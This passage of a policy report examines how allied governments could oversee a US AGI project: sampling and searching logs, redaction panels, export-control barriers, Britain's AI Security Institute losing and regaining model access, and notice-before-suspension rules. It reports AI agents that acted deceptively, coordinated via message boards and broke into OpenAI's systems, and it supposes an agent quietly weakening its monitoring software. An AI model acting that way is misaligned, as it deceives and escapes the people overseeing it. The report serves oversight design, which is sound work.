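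The amount of material was the greatest difficulty. A transcript of a million tokens takes about 50 hours to read, and many were several times longer. One person working full time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts of even that length. METR therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data in an early draft, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR found no sign that the model was lying but was not confident in its own ability to notice. Allied reviewers would be safer with a model that the host had not built, running on a machine inside the project.

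METR did not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse. It also excluded the earlier use of message boards during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

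Some readers thought OpenAI had kept too much control. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, one called for the same access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. METR praised OpenAI's openness and stood by its conclusions, but admitted it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. An allied government that depends on the host's goodwill could feel the same pressure.

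### Why reviewers need to search

Reviewers who cannot read every log entry and do not trust the host to choose which ones they see might examine a random sample. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach, they would need to read about three divided by the share of entries that record a breach, or about 3,000 entries if one in 1,000 does.

| Share of entries that record a breach | Entries to read | Time at one minute each |
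|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 50,000 hours |

If one log entry in 10,000 records a breach, a reviewer would need about twelve and a half working weeks to check a sample large enough to be likely to include one. If the rate is one in a million, the sample would take one person 25 years. A serious breach could be at least that rare, since stealing the weights might leave only one entry in a log of billions.

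The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every breach they read. METR found that messages and fragments of reasoning were hard to understand without much of the surrounding text. If reviewers recognised only half the breaches, they would need to read about 60,000 entries instead of 30,000.

Searching a log can greatly reduce the number of entries reviewers must read to find a breach. Suppose a log has 10 million entries, of which 1,000 record breaches. A search for unusual permissions and transfers outside working hours returns 20,000 entries, including 900 of the breaches. Since 4.5 per cent of the results are breaches, reading 66 of them at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The other 100 breaches are among the nearly 10 million entries the search did not return, and reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of those to have the same chance of finding one.

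A search finds only what reviewers think to look for. In the Hugging Face case, searching for the main board's name would have missed any agent that communicated only through other channels. Reviewers could therefore read every entry in the smallest and most serious categories, search the rest, and also read a random sample in case their search terms miss something.

Search terms can reveal an ally's secrets to the host. Suppose an informant tells an allied intelligence service that the project is using its model to break into the ally's tax system. If a reviewer types that system's name into the host's computer, the host learns what the ally suspects and may identify the informant. Search results can also reveal the host's secrets to the ally. If a search for one foreign ministry returns 40 masked entries and a search for another returns none, the reviewer learns which one the United States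 is targeting.

The overseers in the bank-transfer programme addressed the second danger by checking that each search was narrow and justified. The host could ask for the same check on allied searches, but a written justification might reveal more than the search itself. As a compromise, the two sides could agree on a standard list of searches that reviewers run every month, so that most searches reveal no particular suspicion. Reviewers could run any other searches on an isolated machine that both sides had inspected.

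The isolated machine could keep a chained log of the reviewers' searches and send only the log's fingerprint to the host, so the host would not see the searches as they happened. If the host later suspected that a reviewer had been looking for secrets instead of breaches, a joint panel could open the log and check it against the fingerprint.

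## Limiting what allied reviewers can learn and pass on

A reviewer who can search logs and test models will learn more than the agreement requires. The host needs rules on how reviewers use and share that knowledge, and the allies need to make sure those rules do not also keep reviewers from reporting bad news.

### The case against letting reviewers in

An American security officer could argue that reviewers can do serious damage without access to the weights. If an allied institute finds that a model can break into a widely used program, its report describes a working attack that anyone who steals the report can use until someone fixes the program. A thief can also use a stolen report on jailbreaks to get dangerous help from the model.

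Even a minor finding can have large effects once governments hear of it. In June 2026, a researcher at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, and Amazon's chief executive told American officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government treated the finding as a threat to national security. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. An allied ministry could overreact to a reviewer's report in the same way.

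A model's answers can also be used to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of copying its models' abilities this way. An institute needs 299 runs to look for a one-in-a-hundred behaviour, which would use about 22 billion tokens if each run used GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy. Much of that is probably text the model reads repeatedly, but the rest would show an imitator how a leading model plans an attack.

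An official who saw test results every month could also estimate how fast the project's models were improving. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed. A sudden run of requests to test models that write code would suggest where the research was heading.

The officer's last point is that the United States cannot make a reviewer forget a secret, although it can change a password. But the people who read the reviewer's reports pose a greater danger. In the earlier illustration, each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it. If thirty Americans know it, the chance of a leak is 3 per cent. Adding forty reviewers from eight allies raises the chance to about 7 per cent, and if each reviewer's report then goes to ten officials at home, it reaches 38 per cent.

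These risks do not all justify the same restrictions, so the limits suggested in the table vary with how long the information is likely to stay useful. A software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once its owner fixes it, while a training method may stay useful for years.

| Information | Main danger | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks and jailbreaks | Others can use them at once | Only the severity leaves the site until someone fixes the flaw |
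| Full transcripts and reasoning | Others can train a model on them | Reviewers keep permanent access to a sealed copy at the project, and the ally agrees never to train on it |
| Scores and dates of model changes | They show the pace of research | Governments receive broad bands every few months, and exact figures if a model crosses an agreed danger level |

The marginal risk also depends on who else can already use the model. People can distill a public model without being inspectors, so the objection is strongest for models the project has never released.

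### From appointment to the last notebook

NATO has detailed rules for protecting American secrets in foreign hands. The United States shares some nuclear information with its allies under a 1964 agreement known as ATOMAL, after the marking on its documents. *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag, tot samenwerking* (2020), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series, contains the security annex.

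**Appointment and clearance.** Under ATOMAL, each person's own government investigates and clears them. The person's duties must also require the information, whatever their rank or clearance. American security teams may visit allied agencies to check how well they protect the information. The bank-transfer programme was stricter, because the United States itself had to clear the European overseer. For an AGI project, allies could keep a pool of reviewers whom both sides have already cleared. The host could object to a reviewer within a fixed time, but the ally would choose the replacement, so the host could not fill the team with people it expected to be lenient. ATOMAL also requires a final interview that reminds people of their continuing duty of secrecy. An AI agreement could add a waiting period before a former reviewer joins a competing developer.

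**Place of work.** ATOMAL documents can go to allied capitals, where governments must keep sensitive ones in areas with controlled access. An AGI project could let summaries go to capitals under similar rules but keep raw logs and full reasoning in a room on site. Reviewers would also need somewhere private to talk, which might be an ally's embassy, because the host could watch or record a room it controls.

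Copying an ATOMAL document marked Secret or Top Secret requires American approval, except in an emergency. Translations, extracts, and notes of what someone saw or heard keep the original's restrictions. The rule on notes matters most for AI, because an engineer may reveal a training method in conversation. Reviewers could leave with a standard form containing the agreed answers, such as whether the hashes matched, and keep their notebooks in a safe at the project.

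The annex tells allies to destroy information when they no longer need it, but sets no deadline. Each March they must report which documents they received the year before and who has them, and certify that they have physically counted everything they hold. If anything is missing, they must investigate and explain. Destroying notes early would be a mistake in AI oversight, because evaluators may need to go back to finished tests. The project could store the notes for as long as it uses the model, plus a few years, while the allies hold a hash of each file. Nobody should destroy notes that bear on an open dispute.

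**Redactions.** Under ATOMAL, allies must respect the classification the United States gives its information, and only the United States can lower it. This is reasonable for secrets shared to plan a common defence, but it works badly for documents about the United States' own conduct.

### When the host redacts what embarrasses it

Suppose reviewers report that a model copied files to an unapproved server on 3 May, that it did so through a specific flaw they identify in the project's network, and that staff noticed nine days later. The host has a good reason to remove the description of the flaw, which could help a thief. It may also want to remove the nine-day delay, which would not help a thief but would make its monitoring look poor. If the host alone decides what to remove, it can delete both and cite national security each time.

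One remedy is a panel that both sides trust, whose members read the full text. None of the treaties or proposals discussed here has such a panel for redactions, so the design has to draw on other arrangements. ATOMAL offers a partial model. If an inspection finds a security problem that a member state does not correct, NATO's Secretary General takes it to the alliance's council and recommends a special team to investigate. But those inspections check whether allies protect American secrets, not whether the United States has withheld too much. American law also has a way to settle disagreements about nuclear secrecy. Two agencies jointly decide whether data on the military use of atomic weapons can be published, and under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the president decides when they disagree.

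The panel could have one member from the host, one from the allies and a third whom both sides accept before any dispute arises. All three would have clearance and work at the project. In the earlier illustration, adding three people to the thirty who know a secret raises the chance of a leak only from 3.0 to 3.2 per cent.

For each redaction, the host would give a reason from a closed list, such as protecting weights, training methods, unfixed flaws or intelligence operations, but not avoiding embarrassment. The panel would then ask what the sentence would let a thief do that they could not do otherwise. In the example, it would probably remove the name of the flaw and restore the nine days. When deleting a whole sentence would hide too much, the panel could substitute a phrase such as "a known type of network flaw".

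A disputed passage should be withheld until the panel rules, because a secret can't be taken back once it is released. But withholding it gives the host a reason to contest everything and wait. The agreement could give the panel ten days to rule and, if the passage bears on a planned deployment, pause the waiting period until the panel decides.

Reviewers know what the host has cut from their own reports, but not what it has cut from documents that arrive already redacted, so they cannot tell which of those deletions to challenge. The panel should therefore check a random sample of them. If the host has made 200 deletions and 20 are improper, checking 20 at random gives the panel an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one improper deletion.

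The host could still ignore a ruling, since it holds the documents. The allies' report could then record that the panel ordered the passage restored and the host refused. Allied ministers would not see the passage, but they would learn that protecting the secret was probably not the host's reason for hiding it.

### When a test counts as an export

A host that wants to admit reviewers may still need a legal basis for doing so. The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, govern what American companies may send abroad. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled training method to a British reviewer.

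On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these rules to whole AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, although the regulations do not count lawful residents as foreign. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

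According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Commerce alone could therefore have shut out every allied reviewer in an evening, whatever the State Department or the Pentagon had promised them.

On 26 June Lutnick partly eased the order. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 without a licence, and so could their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". A source told The Indian Express that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic described them as American organisations, so the list may have done nothing for a foreign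 government's testing institute. The format would still suit allied oversight, because it authorised a named body and its staff together instead of requiring a licence for each person.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future releases.

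The original order's legality is doubtful. Someone who sends a question to a model sees only the reply, not the weights or code, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, according to Harvard Law Review. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, according to Mayer Brown. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but it also covered Canadians and Britons. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

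The department's best answer is probably that access starts to resemble a transfer if someone can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, which is known as distillation. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

A rule that took effect in November 2026 removed the listed export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, although the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export. A future administration might apply the same reasoning to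 remote use of models.

Allied reviewers therefore need written authorisation before they start, even for tests that most lawyers would not call exports. It should cover remote queries, logs and conversations. Conversations may need it most, because explaining a method is closer to the traditional idea of releasing technology than answering a prompt is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that contractors and automated systems that reach a model indirectly may also be covered, so the authorisation should include the institute's technicians and testing software. It should also settle the status of staff from outside the alliance, since giving access to an Indian citizen at a British institute could count as an export to India. ATOMAL avoids this problem by admitting only citizens of NATO countries.

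If the US government ran the project itself, many of its secrets would probably be classified, and an export licence would not be enough to share them. Congress has passed a law that lets the government share some kinds of nuclear secrets with allies but not others.

### How nuclear law drew the line

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making or using the materials that fuel them. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, the United States may not exchange such data with other nations except as the section on international cooperation allows.

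In 1954 that section limited what allies could learn mainly by type of information. The president could let the Defense Department tell allies what they needed to plan their defence, train their forces and judge an enemy's nuclear strength. Allies could learn a weapon's size, weight, shape, yield and effects, and how forces would deliver it, but nothing else about its design. The Defense Department could share even those facts only if it and the Atomic Energy Commission both judged that they would not reveal important information about the nuclear components. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation* (1956) reprints this text with the first NATO agreement based on it.

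Congress loosened the rule in 1958, according to the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*. The United States could now share design information that allies needed for the permitted purposes, which grew to include building compatible delivery systems. It could also share information to help another country improve its own warheads, but only if that country had already made "substantial progress" in developing them. In both cases, the ally must be contributing materially to the common defence, and the president must find that sharing will promote American security without unreasonable risk.

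The 1964 ATOMAL agreement, reproduced in Likumi.lv's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation*, follows the looser rule. Its technical annex lists 13 categories of information, including the numbers, locations and yields of weapons available to NATO, how commanders control them, their safety features, and what crews need to know to deliver them or recover them after an accident. No category covers how to design or build a warhead, though the last allows anything else that American officials consider necessary and lawful to share. The annex excludes military reactors and the engines of nuclear submarines. The United States decides what information is necessary and who may see it, and allies cannot appeal.

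Allies received this information to plan alongside the United States, with no right to check on what it was doing. A provision added to the Act in 1994 comes closer to oversight. It lets the president share nuclear data needed for "the verification of a treaty" if sharing it serves the security of both countries and creates no unreasonable risk. Congress has thus accepted that checking an agreement can be a reason to share secrets. An AGI project would need a new law with a similar clause, because this one covers only nuclear data.

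### An equivalent line for AI

The nuclear categories suggest a division of AI information. The pairings below are an inference.

| Nuclear information | AI equivalent | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yields and effects | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Share |
| Safety features and recovery after accidents | Safeguards, incident reports and shutdown procedures | Share, but hold back unfixed flaws |
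| Numbers, locations and control of weapons | Numbers of running copies, sites and people who can approve their use | Share with cleared reviewers |
| What a crew needs to deliver a weapon | What an evaluator needs to run a test, such as tools and settings | Share for that test |
| Design of nuclear components | Weights, training methods and code | Withhold |
| Submarine engines and military reactors | Unrelated classified work on the same site | Withhold |

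The comparison fails most clearly in the first row, because a record of a successful cyberattack may let a reader repeat it, while knowing the size of a bomb's explosion does not let anyone cause one. A designer should therefore separate the score from the transcript, and the transcript from any working attack it contains. Similarly, reviewers could ask how large a sudden improvement was and whether the project tested for new dangers, but not why the improvement happened.

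A joint judgement like the one required in 1954 would help with such borderline cases. The project and a separate American agency could decide whether each new kind of test data reveals anything important about training, and allies could appeal to the redaction panel. Deciding by category in advance would be quicker than arguing over every document.

The "substantial progress" rule transfers less well to AI. An ally that already trains comparable models would learn less from American methods, which is a reason to show it more. But its companies would be the most likely to compete with the project. Commercial rivalry did not pose the same problem for the 1958 test, so an AI version might allow sharing more with such an ally about security and safeguards, but no more about training.

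Allies should also ask for the list of categories to be public. NATO kept ATOMAL's technical annex secret until 2000, according to the treaty's status list, *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation*. For the agreement's first 35 years in force, members of allied parliaments without clearance could not see which subjects it covered or judge whether their governments were learning enough.

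## Keeping the host from withdrawing access

Rules on clearances and redactions matter only while the host keeps letting reviewers in, and that access can easily stop. In autumn 2026, according to press reports, a White House office asked two companies to withhold their new models from British testers, and at least one appears to have complied. Congress had passed no law against British testing, and neither government had cancelled an agreement.

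### How Britain lost and regained access

AISI's position looked strong until the summer. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But on 12 June the American export order had closed both models to foreigners. After the order ended on 30 June, Mythos 5 was still open only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was still working with the government to include partners abroad. By mid-July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

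On 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Its announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time it had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times.

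Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. According to Mint, de Zoete added that AISI still received other leading models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, but that nobody had confirmed it.

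On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, but the British government said publicly only that AISI continued to work closely with Washington and the developers (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

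The American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, noted that the developers were American, and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The security argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is most dangerous to whoever has not yet fixed them. But it justifies a head start of a few weeks rather than an open-ended wait, and British agencies use much of the same software. The claim of a settled policy is consistent with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra only if American testers had already finished with that model.

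On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that anyone reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

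| Event | What someone said on the record | What rests on unnamed sources or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 stays with US organisations | Anthropic and AISI's director both said so | Whether Washington had asked for this |
| White House request to OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing from either government | An American and a British official described or confirmed it |
| Reversal of the request | Narayan said AISI could test the latest models | That Washington had changed its policy, and on what terms |

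Narayan's example, Gemini 4 Argon, is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example did not show that either company had resumed sharing. AISI's tests of a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra in November showed that OpenAI had. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because Narayan did not list all the models AISI was evaluating, which left open whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

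*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had gone at least 40 days without Mythos 5.1, counting from that model's release.

AISI could still have bought access to Fable 5.1 like any other customer. This would have been a partial substitute for Mythos 5.1 because the two are the same model with different safeguards, as Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains. But the institute would have lost the chance to test before release or with fewer safeguards. If an AGI project never released its best model, allies would have no public version to test instead.

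The British government's own secrecy made it easier for Washington to interrupt access. In a written answer in January, Narayan refused to give Parliament a running commentary on the models under test (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. Parliament also struggled to question the institute. On 7 September the chair of the Commons business committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). An agreement could require both governments to publish, a few months after each release, which models the host had offered and when, so that any gap would become public without a leak.

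### What goodwill and law can each secure

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would have to pass a law to change this. The European Union had less early access than Britain but now has more legal power. In July 2026 it had access to one OpenAI cyber model and was still seeking Mythos. Since August the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

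Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate such a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, or to judge whether a company follows the rules when its documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

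The law generally doesn't cover research and testing before a developer puts a model on the EU market, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The comparison below applies these rules to the access an ally would want.

| What the ally wants | Goodwill, as in Britain | Law, as in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Possible while the developer and Washington agree | Hard to compel before the model reaches the EU market |
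| A model sold only in the United States | Possible, but Britain did not get Mythos 5.1 at launch | Probably out of reach |
| A version without safeguards | AISI does this regularly | The Commission could ask, but a company might dispute it |
| Access that Washington opposes | Can end after an informal request | The developer must choose between a European fine and trouble at home |
| A secret project run by the US government | Possible if Washington wants it | Almost certainly out of reach |

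The fourth row is the hardest for the EU. A European fine gives a developer a reason to resist an informal American request and might persuade it to lobby Washington, but the fine is unlikely to outweigh a binding American order. After the June export order, the Commission said that security was a common problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, but it could not make Washington lift the order. A developer could also keep a model off the European market, in which case European testers would lose access along with customers.

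Voluntary access covers more models than legal rights do, but either the developer or its government can withdraw it. An ally's own laws give it a right that still applies during a dispute, though mainly over products sold on its territory. An ally might want both kinds of access to a private American project. If the US government controls the project, the ally would need commitments from that government.

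### A written agreement with notice before suspension

An agreement could require the host to give allies, for example, 30 days' written notice before suspending access. In the June debate, a member of the House of Lords said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act on the export order. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates from national AI safety institutes who met in Seoul the following month asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action.

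A month's notice would give reviewers time to finish tests already under way, secure their records and run several of the four-day searches for rare behaviour described earlier. The host would still need to act at once if a reviewer leaked a secret. The bank-data treaty between the United States and the EU likewise treats a breach differently from an ordinary withdrawal. An AGI agreement could limit an immediate suspension to the person or site involved.

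The host can leave existing access in place and not offer the next model, so requiring notice would not have solved the problem in September. The agreement therefore needs a rule for new models. American agencies could have a fixed head start, after which access opens automatically unless the president's office objects in writing. With a 14-day limit and no objection, AISI would have received Mythos 5.1 by 15 September, even if the 14 days had started only at its release.

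One office should have the sole power to suspend access. In 2026, the June order came from the Commerce Department, and the September request reportedly came from the cyber director's office.

The host would lose speed and the ability to threaten a sudden suspension of access. It might also have to explain its reasons for a suspension. If some of them rest on secret intelligence, the agreement could let the host share those with one cleared allied official. In return, the agreement would put the host's head start in writing, and the host would receive the allies' findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public. Predictable access also gives allies less reason to fund a rival project or pass laws that burden American companies.

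A later president could still withdraw from a written agreement, and even a treaty approved by the Senate gives way in American courts to a newer law. Britain could seek broader rules when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that he hoped for a global agreement (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*). But in September Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", so an agreement between a few allies is probably easier to get.

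### Duties in the host's own law

Congress could write allied access into the law that funds or authorises the project. The law would list the kinds of access, specify which officials can suspend them, and require those officials to give the congressional intelligence committees a written reason within a few days of any suspension. A suspension could lapse after 60 days unless the president renewed it. This arrangement, like the others in this section, is a suggested design that combines features of existing practice.

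Such a law would also address informal requests like the one in September. Companies that depend on the government for contracts and permission to release models have good reason to comply with a request even if no court could enforce it. A legal duty to admit allied reviewers would give the project's contractors grounds to refuse such requests. The law could also void any instruction to withhold access unless an official had signed it and told the ally within a day.

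The current American commitments are weaker. The White House accord on AI, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. The companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The published milestones do not mention allied governments.

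But the accord has already helped some outsiders get deeper access than allied governments usually do. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, who can receive unreleased models, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them (IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of them, Apollo Research, is among the British firms and research bodies that have grown up around AISI. Apollo has to answer OpenAI's questions about its work but not the British government's, and it and OpenAI could end the arrangement by contract. A law could build on this by letting allied governments nominate one of the project's evaluators, who would report to them as well as to the host.

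The main drawback for the host is that the duty would limit the president's freedom to act and bind future administrations. The White House might also fear that Congress would use the reports to interfere in the project. Congress has a reason to agree, because reviewers whom the executive branch did not appoint could tell it things it might not otherwise learn. The president might accept the duty in exchange for the project's budget or allied money. Allies should expect an exception for national security like the one in the American law on chemical inspections. They could ask that only the president be allowed to use it, in writing and for a limited time.

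### Dependence on allied chip-making equipment

Allies can also use their role in the chip supply chain to discourage withdrawal. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print patterns on the most advanced AI chips. Japanese companies supply other essential tools and materials, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and much of the memory. These countries could agree to keep supplying an American project as long as it keeps its promises on access.

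On 15 November, the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The State Department said that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). SI, short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The National lists Britain, Japan and South Korea as attending, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan. The declaration commits its signatories to protecting shared supply chains. The reported terms do not include access to American models, although allies could ask for that in the next round of talks.

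Delay weakens the threat to halt deliveries of new chipmaking machines. Machines that ASML has already installed will go on making chips, so a halt might not reduce an AGI project's computing power for a year or more. Suppose the host would gain 4 by shutting out the allies and lose 10 without new machines. If it sees only a 30 per cent chance that the loss will still matter by the time it takes effect, its expected loss is 3, which is too small to deter it. A smaller penalty that takes effect sooner can work better. If the host would lose 6 without repairs and spare parts, and that loss has an 80 per cent chance of mattering, its expected loss is 4.8, which is more than it would gain.

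The United States could also retaliate. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, and American export rules already apply to many foreign products that contain American technology. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence. So a threat to cut off chip equipment over one late test report would not be believable, and carrying it out would hurt the ally's own companies. Countries other than Britain hold most of the leverage, but Britain has the strongest testing institute, so the allies would have to act together.

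A formal link between chips and access would require the host to accept that foreign governments could slow its most important project. The host would probably respond by building more equipment at home, which would gradually reduce the allies' leverage. But it already depends on allied suppliers. An agreement could commit the allies not to interrupt supplies for other reasons and to refuse the same equipment to the host's rivals. Washington might value those commitments more than the freedom to exclude a few reviewers.

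Allies can also withhold smaller things. An institute could delay sharing its test results or recall its staff from joint work if the host stopped supplying models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should develop its expertise in subjects like verification technology, partly so that its influence does not depend entirely on early access. That would make Britain's help more valuable to Washington and leave AISI with useful work if access were interrupted.

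### Shared technical controls

The host might reject kill switches and split keys because they would give allies power over the project's machines. A milder control could protect only the allies' access. The project's software could refuse to run more than a set number of copies of a new model until it had received a digital receipt from allied institutes confirming that they could test it. A receipt would not mean approval. If an institute had access and still refused to sign, a neutral panel could issue the receipt instead.

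Under this system, the host could not forget to offer a model or quietly delay one because of an informal request. Someone would have to override the software, and the allies would receive a log of the override. The host could still withdraw access, because it would own the building and the machines. The system would mainly make withdrawal visible and prevent lower-ranking officials from causing it on their own.

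The largest drawback for the host would be the risk of a fault blocking a launch. If the software needed receipts from all five allies in a group, and each ally's signing system was down 1 per cent of the time, a fault would block about 5 per cent of launches (1 − 0.99^5). If receipts from any three were enough, independent faults would block about one launch in 100,000, but the host could exclude two of the five allies. To guard against this, the software could accept three receipts for the launch and give the other allies a week to report that they had no access.

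Hackers might also attack the signing systems to delay the project. A separate emergency procedure, with the short time limit and report to allies described earlier, would reduce that risk. The host might agree because software that refuses to run unregistered models would not only reassure the allies but also stop the host's own employees from running one without the project leaders' knowledge.

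The two sides could also keep a sealed computer at the project that holds each model allies have tested. Under their agreement, reviewers could go on testing those models during a suspension but would not receive new ones. The weights could stay in the United States, but the host could still keep reviewers out. Placing the computer in an allied country would make it harder for the host to shut off, but would give up the secrecy the arrangement is meant to protect.

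## Judging whether the oversight is real

An ally could keep its access to an AGI project for years and still not know whether the project is safe. Reviewers might arrive on schedule, test every model the host offers and write reports that change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

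Four tests can help an ally judge whether an oversight arrangement is real. The list is this report's inference, because no proposal discussed here sets out all four together. Suppose an AI agent inside the project has quietly weakened the software that monitors it.

1. Would reviewers notice? Some test, log or interview open to them has to show that the monitoring has changed.
2. Would they understand it? They have to tell sabotage from an ordinary software fault and judge how much it matters.
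3. Could they tell if the host showed them a false picture? The host might hand over the log of a different, healthy machine.
4. Could they act in time? Their warning has to slow or stop wider use of the agent before it does harm.

Reviewers have to pass all four tests. If they had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each, they would pass all four only 41 per cent of the time. If their chances were 95 per cent on three tests and 20 per cent on the fourth, they would pass all four 17 per cent of the time, so an ally usually gains most by raising its lowest chance.

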